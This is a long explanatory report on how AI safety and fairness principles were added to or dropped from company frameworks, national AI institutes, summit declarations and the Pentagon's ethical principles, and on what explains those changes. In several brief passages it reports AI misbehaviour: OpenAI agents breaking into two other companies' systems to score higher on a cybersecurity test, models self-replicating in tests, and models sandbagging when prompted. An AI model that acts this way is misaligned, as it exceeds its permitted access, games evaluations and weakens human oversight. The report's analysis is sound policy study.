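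Anthropic's changelog and updates page record no case in which the company paused because a required safeguard was missing. The closest example of a framework causing a pause is OpenAI's handling of Astra.

OpenAI had already stopped some work for a different reason. In July 2026, its AI agents broke into the systems of two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios, Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) on the latest models the company intended to deploy. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

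OpenAI attributed the slowdown to both the breach and the evidence about Astra, so the framework accounts for only part of it. Astra had no role in the Hugging Face breach, and no earlier model had reached the Critical level, so a model below the threshold for safeguards during development had caused a serious incident during testing. OpenAI concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. It estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

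Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and may extend the delay in January. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the decision more broadly as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

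Amodei called the decision proactive and said no incident had prompted it. It appears to be a voluntary pause of the kind Anthropic had reserved the right to make in version 3.1, nine months after it gave up the duty to make one. In the same essay, he called stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", but said the field needed to slow down.

Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement, so investors apparently did not expect the company to lose its position in six weeks. But the rise is weak evidence, because rumours had circulated the weekend before that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

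Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones, and the wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for significantly more powerful models. The company has promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On 2 December, Anthropic's scaling policy (2026) was still at version 3.4, so it did not yet include the six-week delay or the 14-day wait.

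## Fairness and the word safety in civilian policy

The company frameworks that contain pause commitments deal mostly with people misusing AI and with AI escaping human control. Governments have used the word "safety" more broadly, for three kinds of harm:

- errors and bias, as when a medical chatbot misses heart attacks, or misses them more often in women than in men;
- misuse, as when someone gets the chatbot to help make a poison;
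- loss of control, as when an AI system copies itself to another computer so that its operators cannot switch it off.

Fairness is the principle that AI should not treat people worse because of traits such as race or sex. In 2025 Britain and the United States both took "safety" out of the names of their government AI institutes. Both institutes kept testing for misuse but cut back their work on bias, and the British institute also kept its research on loss of control over AI.

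### Britain's AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute

The UK government planned to focus the first AI safety summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, on misuse and loss of control. It considered bias, discrimination and misinformation serious, but thought existing international and domestic processes could deal with them best.

The UK government then gave its new AI Safety Institute a wider remit. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for early tests of advanced models: capabilities that help malicious users, effects on society, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. The effects on society included "biased outputs and reasoning" and systemic discrimination. The institute might also develop techniques for finding bias in training data.

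Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the institute's new name on 14 February 2025. The press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", but quoted Kyle as saying that its work "won't change". Both statements can be true only if the institute had done little work on bias. Kyle implied this ten days later in a statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), which said the new name reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on". That may describe the institute's work, but it doesn't match the 2023 remit.

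| Kind of harm | Remit in 2023 | Remit and research after the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Errors and bias | Tests for biased outputs and discrimination | No focus on bias; research on unreliable outputs and over-reliance on AI |
| Misuse | Cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, disinformation | Cyber attacks and weapons, plus a new team on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse |
| Loss of control | Models that deceive operators, copy themselves or resist intervention | The same dangers, with more detailed tests |

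The AI Security Institute's later *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk, none of which is about discrimination: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Under societal resilience, which was new in 2025, researchers study the effects of relying on AI across the economy, including harm to health from unreliable answers. The institute therefore still studies some errors, but not whether they harm some groups more than others.

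Research on loss of control continued under the new name. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models' success rate on its tests of self-replication rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 60 percent in 2025. Models could also sometimes "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test, when researchers prompted them to. The institute had not yet found evidence that models tried to do either spontaneously.

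Kyle presented the work on bias as relocated, saying that his department dealt with it through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge. He said the department dealt with safe adoption through its work on AI assurance, which means checking that systems are trustworthy. But the competition supports people who develop remedies for bias, while the institute tests the most advanced models, often before release. Kyle named no other body that would test those models for discrimination, so that part of the work apparently was not reassigned.

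Critics reacted mainly to the narrower remit. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted objectors including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The American AI Now Institute was more concerned about the agency's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It saw the partnership as a move towards using advanced AI in defence, where it thought the models' security flaws could endanger the country.

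By November 2026, loss of control had become the institute's most prominent subject. In a letter to Andy Burnham, the prime minister, the institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though this remained "highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) also quotes the letter's statement that "current safety techniques have significant limitations". Britain was still worried about advanced AI after the change of name.

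### The American institute's new name and instructions

The US AI Safety Institute was part of NIST, the standards institute in the Commerce Department. The first reported change was to the agreement NIST makes with outside researchers who join the institute's research consortium. In March 2025 Wired reported that the new version no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members, and asked them to prioritize "reducing ideological bias". The earlier version had encouraged research into models that discriminate by gender, race, age or wealth. Someone comparing only the government's published strategies would miss this change, because the agreement is not a strategy document.

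Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced on 3 June that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Five days earlier, the planned name still included "safety", according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), which described a draft press release that gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. The late change suggests that the administration chose the new name more to send a message than to reflect new tasks.

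Lutnick complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations", MeriTalk reported. But the institute never had the power to censor or license models. It tested them with their developers' agreement and wrote voluntary guidance, and CAISI kept both tasks.

FedScoop judged the centre's main role "more or less the same". In an advocacy group's statement, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the centre's core mission. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the centre's tests were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, all of which involve misuse. The examples did not include loss of control, and the word "demonstrable" may make it harder to include, because researchers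 can measure how well a model copies itself in a test but cannot easily demonstrate a disaster that has not happened.

### The order to revise the federal risk framework

NIST also publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies and agencies use to find and reduce the risks of their AI. NIST developed version 1.0 over 18 months with more than 240 organisations and published it in January 2023. The AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the framework.

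NIST had not published a revised framework by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the order. In August, its website still described a new version of the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) as "in progress". Version 1.0 remains the current text, including the passages that the White House wants removed.

How much fairness language the revision removes will depend on how NIST reads the order. The order clearly covers one passage, in the part on how an organisation should govern its AI, where NIST asks for "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" to have priority in managing risk. That passage is about who works on the problem, while the framework's central passage on fairness is about the AI system itself. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* summarises the central passage as saying that trustworthy AI is, among other things, "fair, with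 managed harmful bias". The order does not mention bias, so NIST could delete the workforce passage and keep the one on harmful bias, or treat both as DEI and delete both.

Some coverage has assumed the broader reading. Particle.news's *White House Advances AI Action Plan Into Implementation Phase* said that agencies were removing references to ethics, although ethics is not one of the subjects in the order.

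The revision may also come out under a different title. NIST's November bulletin *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) refers to AI throughout as "Super Intelligence (SI)", the term Trump ordered agencies to use in September.

Federal agencies had already lost stronger rules on fairness in April 2025, when the budget office dropped their binding duties on equity and discrimination.

### Do bias rules distort AI models?

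The Trump administration argues that rules against bias make models less truthful. The Pentagon's objection to ideological "tuning" is a military version of this argument. The best-known example is Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 generated images of Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian people. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people and had not allowed for requests where doing so would be wrong. It apologised and suspended the feature.

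Gemini is good evidence that a crude correction for bias can make a model inaccurate. But no government rule required that correction, nor would NIST's framework, which recommends that organisations measure and manage harmful bias. A test for inaccurate pictures would have caught the error.

Caution is also warranted because a rule that requires one kind of equality can make a model worse by another reasonable standard. Suppose a bank scores borrowers by their risk of default, and one group defaults more often than another. The bank might want a given score to mean the same risk in both groups. It might also want borrowers who would repay to have the same average score in both groups, and likewise for those who would default. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in 2016 that no score can meet all these conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups default equally often.

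The case for keeping bias rules is that they address a real harm that an ordinary accuracy test can miss. In 2019 NIST's own researchers, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, reported that many face-recognition programs wrongly matched photographs of two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the people were Asian or African American than when they were white. Some programs developed in Asia showed no gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that better training data can reduce it.

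A low overall error rate can hide such a gap. Suppose an agency uses fraud-detection software to check 10,000 honest benefit claims. The software wrongly flags 90 of the 9,000 claims from the larger group (1 percent) and 100 of the 1,000 claims from a smaller group (10 percent). The overall error rate is 1.9 percent. An agency that looks only at this figure will think the software works well, although honest people in the smaller group are ten times as likely to face an investigation.

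The two arguments are mostly about different rules. The administration's argument is strong against requiring developers to make a model produce a particular mix of people or opinions, but weak against requiring agencies to measure a model's errors for each group. Measurement does not change the model, and it reveals inaccuracy, which the administration also says it wants to remove. Officials need the measurement to know whether there is a gap between groups, though they must still decide what to do about any gap they find, and that decision involves a real trade-off between kinds of equality.

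### The summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

The international summits began as a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI, as TIME recalled. There have been four, at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and safety has taken up less of each successive declaration as the agenda has widened.

| Summit | How the declaration treats risk | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
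| Bletchley, November 2023 | Warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Treats safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals | 10 countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration; a larger group signed a ministers' statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | Lists "safe, secure and trustworthy" among the qualities AI should have | About 60 countries, including China; the US and Britain refused |
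| New Delhi, February 2026 | Calls for "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" | 86 countries at first, including the US and China |

The Bletchley declaration covered all three kinds of harm. It gave most space to misuse and loss of control, but also said countries needed to address fairness and bias mitigation. The British government's report to Parliament on the summit described misuse and loss of control as "particularly pressing", and also recorded discussion of disinformation and inequality.

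Britain and the United States refused to sign the Paris summit text for different reasons. The British government said that it gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. Britain renamed its institute three days after the summit ended. The US vice president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and that he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety.

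Both signed the New Delhi text a year later. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported that every member of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, had endorsed it. Its seven themes include skills, access to AI, scientific discovery and economic growth. By then the number of signatories had risen to 89 countries and the EU. The declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). That made it easier to sign but can't fully explain why both did, because the Paris text was not binding either.

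Burnham now wants to put safety back at the centre. He hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the G20, which Britain leads in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and incidents, independent experts check how developers manage those risks, and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The list covers misuse and loss of control but omits fairness, which was in the Bletchley declaration.

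### "Safely" in OpenAI's mission statement

OpenAI also took the word out of the mission description in the tax return it files each year as an American nonprofit. Willison (2026), who collected the versions from 2016 to 2024, points out that the description has legal weight because the tax authority can use it to judge whether an organisation deserves its tax exemption.

In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, OpenAI said its mission was to "build general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) that safely benefits humanity", and added that it was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its return for 2024 omits both "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and gives the mission as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

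Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University who noticed the change, linked it to OpenAI's transformation into a more profit-focused business. Fortune (2026) reported concerns that investors with a share of the profits would push safety aside. The timing is consistent with this explanation, since OpenAI released the return in November 2025, just after it restructured. But OpenAI's 2018 charter already stated the mission in almost the same words as the shorter sentence and dealt with safety in a separate section, so the company may simply have copied its usual wording into the form.

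Deleting "safely" removed no specific safeguard, because the word was too general to contain one. OpenAI's rules on dangerous capabilities are in its Preparedness Framework, which requires much more than the old mission statement did. The phrase about financial return is arguably the greater loss, since it clearly stated how investors' interests should affect the company's decisions.

### China's two safety frameworks

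China's main document on AI safety grew while the word "safety" was disappearing from these Western texts. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, issued version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the new version keeps the old structure but classifies risks in more detail and adds principles for grading them.

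The largest change concerns loss of control. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* already listed AI that escapes human control as a possible future risk, along with bias and discrimination. China Daily (2025) reported that version 2.0 made preventing loss of control a governance principle. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, called this a "major leap". *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also found growing concern about misuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter.

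So safety language is not shrinking everywhere, but the comparison has limits. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so Britain's change of name would barely show in Chinese. The word can also include political control of information, and Sheehan and Singer found that the Communist Party remained as focused as before on the content AI produces. A longer Chinese text on safety can therefore mean more protection against dangerous AI, more censorship, or both.

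## Why principles are added and removed

China's safety framework grew in the same years that Britain and the United States took "safety" out of the names of their AI institutes. Engineers in all three countries had much the same technology, so something else must explain part of the difference. There are six common explanations for why principles are added and removed, and each can be tested against dates and texts.

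| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Change of government | Principles change soon after an election, and stay the same in bodies that have no elections |
| Rivalry | A country or company weakens its principles after a rival gains ground or weakens its own |
| Commercial interest | Companies drop rules that cost them customers and keep the cheap ones |
| Experience in use | Revisions cite particular failures or delays, and the rules become more precise |
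| Technical change | Institutions that face the same technology change the same principles |
| Replacement | A dropped principle turns up in a law or in more detailed guidance |

The best evidence for these explanations is a draft that shows the wording before and after a change. An account from a named person who took part is also good evidence, though such people often have a reputation to protect. An anonymous account is weaker because readers cannot question the source. Inference from timing is the weakest, because other events in the same month could also explain the change.

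### How the Pentagon's five principles got in

The best-documented case is the origin of the Pentagon's ethical principles. In July 2018 the department asked the Defense Innovation Board, a civilian advisory body chaired by Google's former head Eric Schmidt, to propose some. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, traces the request to the staff revolt at Google over Project Maven. He argues that the department needed Silicon Valley's engineers and feared more resistance from them. Klare took part in the board's consultations but not in the decision to hold them, so his account of the motive is partly an inference from timing. Congress also required the official in charge of military AI to help develop ethical policies for it, in the annual defence act that became law in August 2018.

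The Defense Innovation Board held closed sessions with experts at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford between January and April 2019. It also held public sessions at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, but cancelled the one at Harvard because of a government shutdown. The supporting document for its *AI Principles* (2019) names 38 people who attended the closed sessions, including Yann LeCun of Facebook, an adviser from the International Committee of the Red Cross, and an organiser from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, then research director at OpenAI, also attended, and his later company, Anthropic, refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026.

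Inside the department, a working group from about 25 organisations met every month. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civil servants also "cross-examined" the draft, looking for ways it might hamper operations. The board named its outside experts but not these officials, so readers can't tell from the record which objections from inside the Pentagon changed the text.

The board chose "traceable" to match the OECD's principles, which the United States had approved in May 2019. It avoided "fairness", a common term in civilian principles, because of a Pentagon saying that fights should not be fair. Its "equitable" principle covers only unintended bias, and the board wrote that some military systems would be justifiably biased. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former researcher at the MIT Media Lab, criticised this in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). He quoted the board's aim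 of targeting enemy combatants "more successfully" but left out the second aim in the same sentence, which was to reduce harm to civilians.

The Defense Innovation Board's members argued most about whether every system needed an off switch. At least seven of them, including Schmidt, debated this at the public meeting on 31 October 2019, according to the board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019). Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* explains that a system slow enough for a person to interrupt might be too slow to be useful. Klare reports that the original text required an ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that misbehaved. Some members thought this left too much to chance, so the board added that the shutdown could be "human or automated". It then approved the principles unanimously.

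### What the department changed before adoption

Mark Esper adopted the principles four months later, in wording that differed from the board's. Anyone can compare the board's text with the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, since both are public.

| Principle | Board, October 2019 | Department, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People remain responsible for development, deployment, use "and outcomes" | "Outcomes" removed; staff must also exercise "care" |
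| Equitable | "Avoid" unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people | "Minimize" unintended bias, whether or not it harms people |
| Traceable | "Technical experts" understand the technology | "Relevant personnel" understand it |
| Reliable | Testing covers safety, security and "robustness" | Testing covers safety, security and "effectiveness" |
| Governable | "Human or automated" shutdown of systems that show "escalatory or other" unintended behaviour | An ability to shut down systems that show unintended behaviour |

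The department also strengthened all five principles by changing "should" to "will". But on the off switch, it returned to nearly the same wording that board members had found too loose.

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre at the time, said lawyers had made most of the changes and that the final text kept the board's "spirit and intent". He pointed out that "relevant personnel" covers more people than "technical experts", according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). The two texts support that point. The loss of "outcomes" is harder to reconcile with the board's intent, because if a well-run system kills the wrong people, an officer responsible only for its "use" can say the use was proper.

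Outside critics doubted that the principles would restrain anyone. Fortune's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) reported that Lucy Suchman, who had attended one of the closed sessions, worried that they were partly "ethics-washing". The Washington think tank CNAS had welcomed the principles in *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019), but warned that they would need strong leadership from the AI centre and support from senior officers.

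The board had seen that the principles might not last, and the first of its twelve recommendations was to formalise them through "policy issuances to ensure the lasting nature" of the principles. Esper used a memorandum instead, and a directive later protected them only in weapons programmes. By 2026 the principles had also lost their original sponsors. The AI centre had become part of a larger office, and in February Defense One (2026) wrote about the board in the past tense.

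### Does a change of government explain the removals?

In Washington, the timing fits well with a change of administration as the cause, since Trump cancelled or replaced Biden's main civilian rules on AI within three months of returning to office. The Brennan Center's *Business of Military AI* had warned that Trump might weaken Biden's rules on AI risk, and that forecast is better evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards.

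NATO's text is also consistent with this explanation. The alliance kept its six principles even after Hegseth left the American ones out of his strategy. But this comparison is weaker than it looks, because NATO decides by consensus and one new government cannot easily rewrite a text that all the others accept. The alliance has also published no new AI strategy since Trump returned to office, so nobody has yet had to decide whether to keep the principles.

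A change of party doesn't predict whether a principle will be added or removed. The Pentagon adopted its five principles under Trump, kept them under Biden and left them out of its strategy when Trump returned. Trump's appointees wanted different things from the technology industry in his two terms. In 2018 they wanted engineers to stop refusing military work. By 2026 most of the large AI companies were willing suppliers, and the department wanted better terms from them. This explanation fits the dates, but it rests on timing and the published text, because no draft of Hegseth's memorandum is public and nobody who worked on it has described the process.

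### Rivalry between states and between companies

Competition with China cannot by itself explain why the principles were added in 2020 or dropped in 2026, because officials cited it both times. In 2020, Esper said the United States had to "accelerate the adoption of AI", and Shanahan presented the principles as a contrast with Russia and China. The board had already argued that early action could decide whether democratic or authoritarian norms prevailed. In 2026, Hegseth justified his strategy by pointing to an arms race.

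For companies, rivalry makes a sharper prediction, which is that each will weaken a commitment after a competitor has done so.

| Date | Change | Does it follow a rival? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI deletes its ban on "military and warfare" uses | No; OpenAI moved before Google |
| February 2025 | Google deletes its bans on weapons and surveillance | Yes; 13 months after OpenAI |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind writes that its safeguards may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | Partly; it refers to what rivals may do |
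| April 2025 | OpenAI allows itself to adjust safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without them | Yes; two months after Google DeepMind |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation to its framework | No; OpenAI had removed persuasion in April |
| February 2026 | Anthropic replaces its pause commitment | Yes; ten months after OpenAI's change |
| February 2026 | Anthropic keeps its two limits on military use | No; OpenAI and Google had deleted their bans |

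All three safety frameworks now expressly make some safeguards depend on what competitors do. This wording is much better evidence of competitors' influence than the order in which companies loosened their rules. The order proves little because, when several companies are loosening their rules, every company after the first will be following another.

Hegseth gave Anthropic an ultimatum on 24 February 2026, according to Brookings' *Does the Anthropic-Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI?*, and Anthropic issued its rewritten scaling policy the same week. It gave up its commitment to pause because rivals might not match it, but kept two other commitments that rivals had not matched. The reason may be that the commitments serve different purposes. Anthropic believed that pausing alone would do little to reduce the danger, but a company can keep itself out of mass surveillance whatever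 its rivals do, even if the surveillance goes ahead with someone else's model.

Companies may also cite rivalry more often than it drives their decisions, because it is a respectable reason to give. OpenAI's list of changes to its framework in April 2025 included the clause on rivals. Zhu found that the list omitted a footnote saying that models distilled or fine-tuned from one below the "High" threshold would ordinarily need no additional safety measures. That footnote also weakened the framework, and rivals' behaviour does not obviously explain it.

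### Commercial interest and the AI Action Plan

Commercial interest best explains Google's 2025 revision. The bans Google deleted could have kept it from winning government contracts, while any customer would welcome the language on testing that it kept. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms fits this explanation poorly because it put government business at risk. A reputation for caution might attract other customers, but if commercial interest can explain both accepting and refusing the terms, it does little to predict which a company will do.

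The evidence on what companies asked the government to do is more direct. In February 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan and received more than 10,000. House Science Committee (2026) staff wrote that the plan "incorporates the feedback" from them. But Dean Ball, the White House adviser who drafted most of the plan, said in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan* that a limited number of comments were extremely useful, for example on power for data centres, and that he had done most of his research before joining the White House. He arrived in mid-April, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*, and by late April the text was about three-quarters the same as the final version.

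Ball's account also shows that few people may get a chance to defend a principle. He sent each agency only the recommendations that concerned it and the others under the same objective, partly to prevent leaks and partly to avoid a drawn-out process. Agencies saw the whole plan only at the last minute. When their comments conflicted, the person who "holds the pen" decided. Ball is a strong source on procedure because he is a named drafter, but he was also describing his own achievement.

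Dinesh, in *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, a student research paper from Georgetown University, compared the plan with submissions from seven companies. Some of the matches are close:

- Meta asked for a nationwide permit for data centres under the Clean Water Act, and the plan proposed exploring one.
- OpenAI asked for exemptions from environmental review, and the plan included some.
- Amazon and Google wanted federal law to override differing state rules, and the plan discouraged federal funding for states with "burdensome" AI regulation.
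- Google, OpenAI and Meta wanted looser export controls, and the plan called for stronger enforcement instead.

Dinesh argues that the similarities cannot be coincidence, because the law requires agencies to consider the comments they receive. But that duty applies only to binding rules, and the plan was a strategy. Seven submissions are also a tiny part of 10,000, and other people may have asked for the same things. The paper therefore shows that companies got much of what they wanted, but not that their submissions were the reason.

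None of the matches Dinesh lists concerns the plan's order to revise the federal risk framework. This is weak evidence that the order came from the administration's own politics and not from the companies. Industry's wish for lighter regulation may have had more effect on principles through another passage. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) told the budget office to work with agencies to revise or repeal anything that "unnecessarily" hinders AI, including guidance documents and policy statements, which contain most government principles on AI.

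### Experience, technical change and replacement

Experience explains additions better than removals. The Pentagon added its flowchart for weapons reviews to deal with a known problem, and OpenAI widened its monitoring of agents for the same reason. Removals seldom come with evidence of a problem, although Anthropic did cite rushed testing when it made its evaluations less frequent. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that other companies may also have learned that their first commitments were badly calibrated. But when a company publishes no reasons, as with xAI's revision of August 2025, outsiders cannot tell whether it learned from experience or backed away from its commitments.

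New technology often prompts a revision but doesn't determine its content. Generative AI led NATO to rewrite its strategy but not its principles, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind made opposite decisions about persuasion in the same year. But technical change helps explain why companies added rules on AI that hides its aims or automates research, since these dangers were remote when the first frameworks appeared.

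A recent act of Congress gives some support to the replacement explanation. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) compares Hegseth's memorandum with the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, which became law three weeks earlier. Section 1533 of the act requires the Pentagon to set up a team to assess AI models. The team's framework must include testing procedures and "principles for the ethical use of AI". Hegseth therefore left the ethical principles out of his strategy shortly after Congress had required the department to include such principles in its assessment framework.

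This does not show that Hegseth dropped the principles because the law had made them redundant. The reasons he gave were ideological, and the provision Courtney describes requires ethical principles without listing them. The department could perhaps satisfy it with the five from 2020 or with a new set built around "objectivity". The act is much more specific about security, requiring a policy within 180 days that covers threats such as model tampering, data leaks and attempts to get past safeguards.

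Other removed principles were not always replaced. The OECD moved its traceability principle to another clause, and the US budget office carried most of its testing duties into the new memorandum. But no comparable rule replaced Google's weapons ban or the duty on developers to report their safety tests to the federal government. Replacement seems to explain revisions by people who still wanted the principle, but not revisions by leaders who wanted to be free of it.

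### Research on voluntary rules

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett argued in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) that companies adopt voluntary rules to head off stricter laws. They found that American factories cut toxic emissions more in states where environmental groups had more members and tougher regulation was therefore more likely. On this theory, voluntary rules should weaken when the threat of law recedes. That fits 2025, when Google, OpenAI and xAI all loosened commitments in the seven months after Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. It does not fit OpenAI's deletion of its military ban, which came less than three months after Biden signed that order. Google's original bans don't fit well either, because the immediate pressure in 2018 came from its own staff.

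The theory works better if employees who might leave also count as a threat. The Pentagon commissioned its principles only a month after Google adopted its bans, and by 2026 Google's staff had lost much of their bargaining power.

Ochigame's essay in The Intercept argues that, to avoid laws that restrict or ban a technology, the industry promotes voluntary principles and mild laws that require technical adjustments. He worked for 14 months in a research group that took part in these discussions, and quotes its director's complaint that an industry-led body would "water down" the group's objections to software used in bail decisions. His argument fits Google's later revision, in 2025. It is less useful for explaining what happened at the Pentagon in 2026, where the customer removed the limits and one supplier fought to keep them.

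Programmes without penalties also tend to attract members who do not intend to follow the rules. King and Lenox (2000) studied Responsible Care, a voluntary programme the American chemical industry set up after the Bhopal disaster, and found that its members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other companies. AI companies likewise judge their own compliance in most cases. But OpenAI's restrictions on Astra show that a company sometimes follows a framework without penalties.

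Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt formal rules partly to look legitimate, and then keep those rules separate from their daily work. An organisation might therefore keep a principle that it does not follow. Deleting the principle would make the organisation look less legitimate, so one would expect quiet edits instead of public repeals. The many unreported changes that Zhu found in company frameworks are consistent with this. Hegseth, by contrast, announced his break with the old meaning of responsible AI in a mocking headline, because the audience he wanted to impress saw the old principles as a weakness. Yet he never cancelled the memorandum that contains them.

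## Whether dropped principles survived in practice

Staff can keep following a principle after their institution deletes it, or ignore one that is still in force, so comparing two versions of a strategy document doesn't show whether a principle survived in practice. For example, a promise to monitor AI systems after deployment has survived its removal from an agency's strategy if the agency still employs people to do the monitoring, pays for their tools, requires them to report faults, and signs contracts that give them access to suppliers' records. The best evidence would be something these staff did, such as having a system switched off after noticing that it made more errors in winter. Job titles and procedures are easier for outsiders to check but prove less, because a monitoring office can exist and do very little monitoring.

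Blaming a decline on the new text also requires knowing how well the agency monitored its systems under the old one. Such measurements are rare, and the Pentagon's case shows how much their absence matters.

### The Pentagon audit of October 2026

GAO's audit of responsible AI, published on 14 October 2026, is the most detailed public evidence of practice inside the Pentagon. GAO surveyed ten parts of the department, asking each how far the team on one AI project had applied the six tenets of 2021. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marine Corps, the commands for special operations and cyber warfare, and three defence agencies. Some of the projects identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance or help with tactical decisions.

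Most officials reported "at least initial steps" on the tenets, according to Eisner. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) includes more of the officials' answers.

| Subject | Answers about the ten projects |
|---|---|
| Governance | All ten had taken at least one step |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set them up in guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up |
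| Formal requirements | Four said that none matched the tenets |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Operational risks | Six had identified some; four had not |

The answers on formal requirements are the most worrying, because engineers and contractors build to the requirements. If the requirements don't mention record-keeping, a contractor has little reason to pay for it. The answers on risk are harder to interpret. A team that looks hard for risks will usually find some, so the four teams that found none may have been less careful.

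Some officials wanted to apply the principles but lacked the means. The Marine Corps said in a response that the department's responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, where much military work takes place. According to Bot Mutiny, the Air Force complained that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. A team using such models cannot fully apply the traceability principle, even if it remains in the strategy document.

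The Responsible AI Division, the part of the CDAO that supports these teams, was also understaffed. The department authorised ten posts for it in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist, but had filled only three by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others while the office was restructuring. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) reports that the deputy secretary moved the CDAO under the research and engineering chief in August 2025 to drive AI adoption.

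GAO recommended that the CDAO deal with these staffing needs and define the role of the council that coordinates responsible AI across the department. The Pentagon agreed by email to do both. It had done neither by 22 October, when Eisner checked, though that was only eight days after publication.

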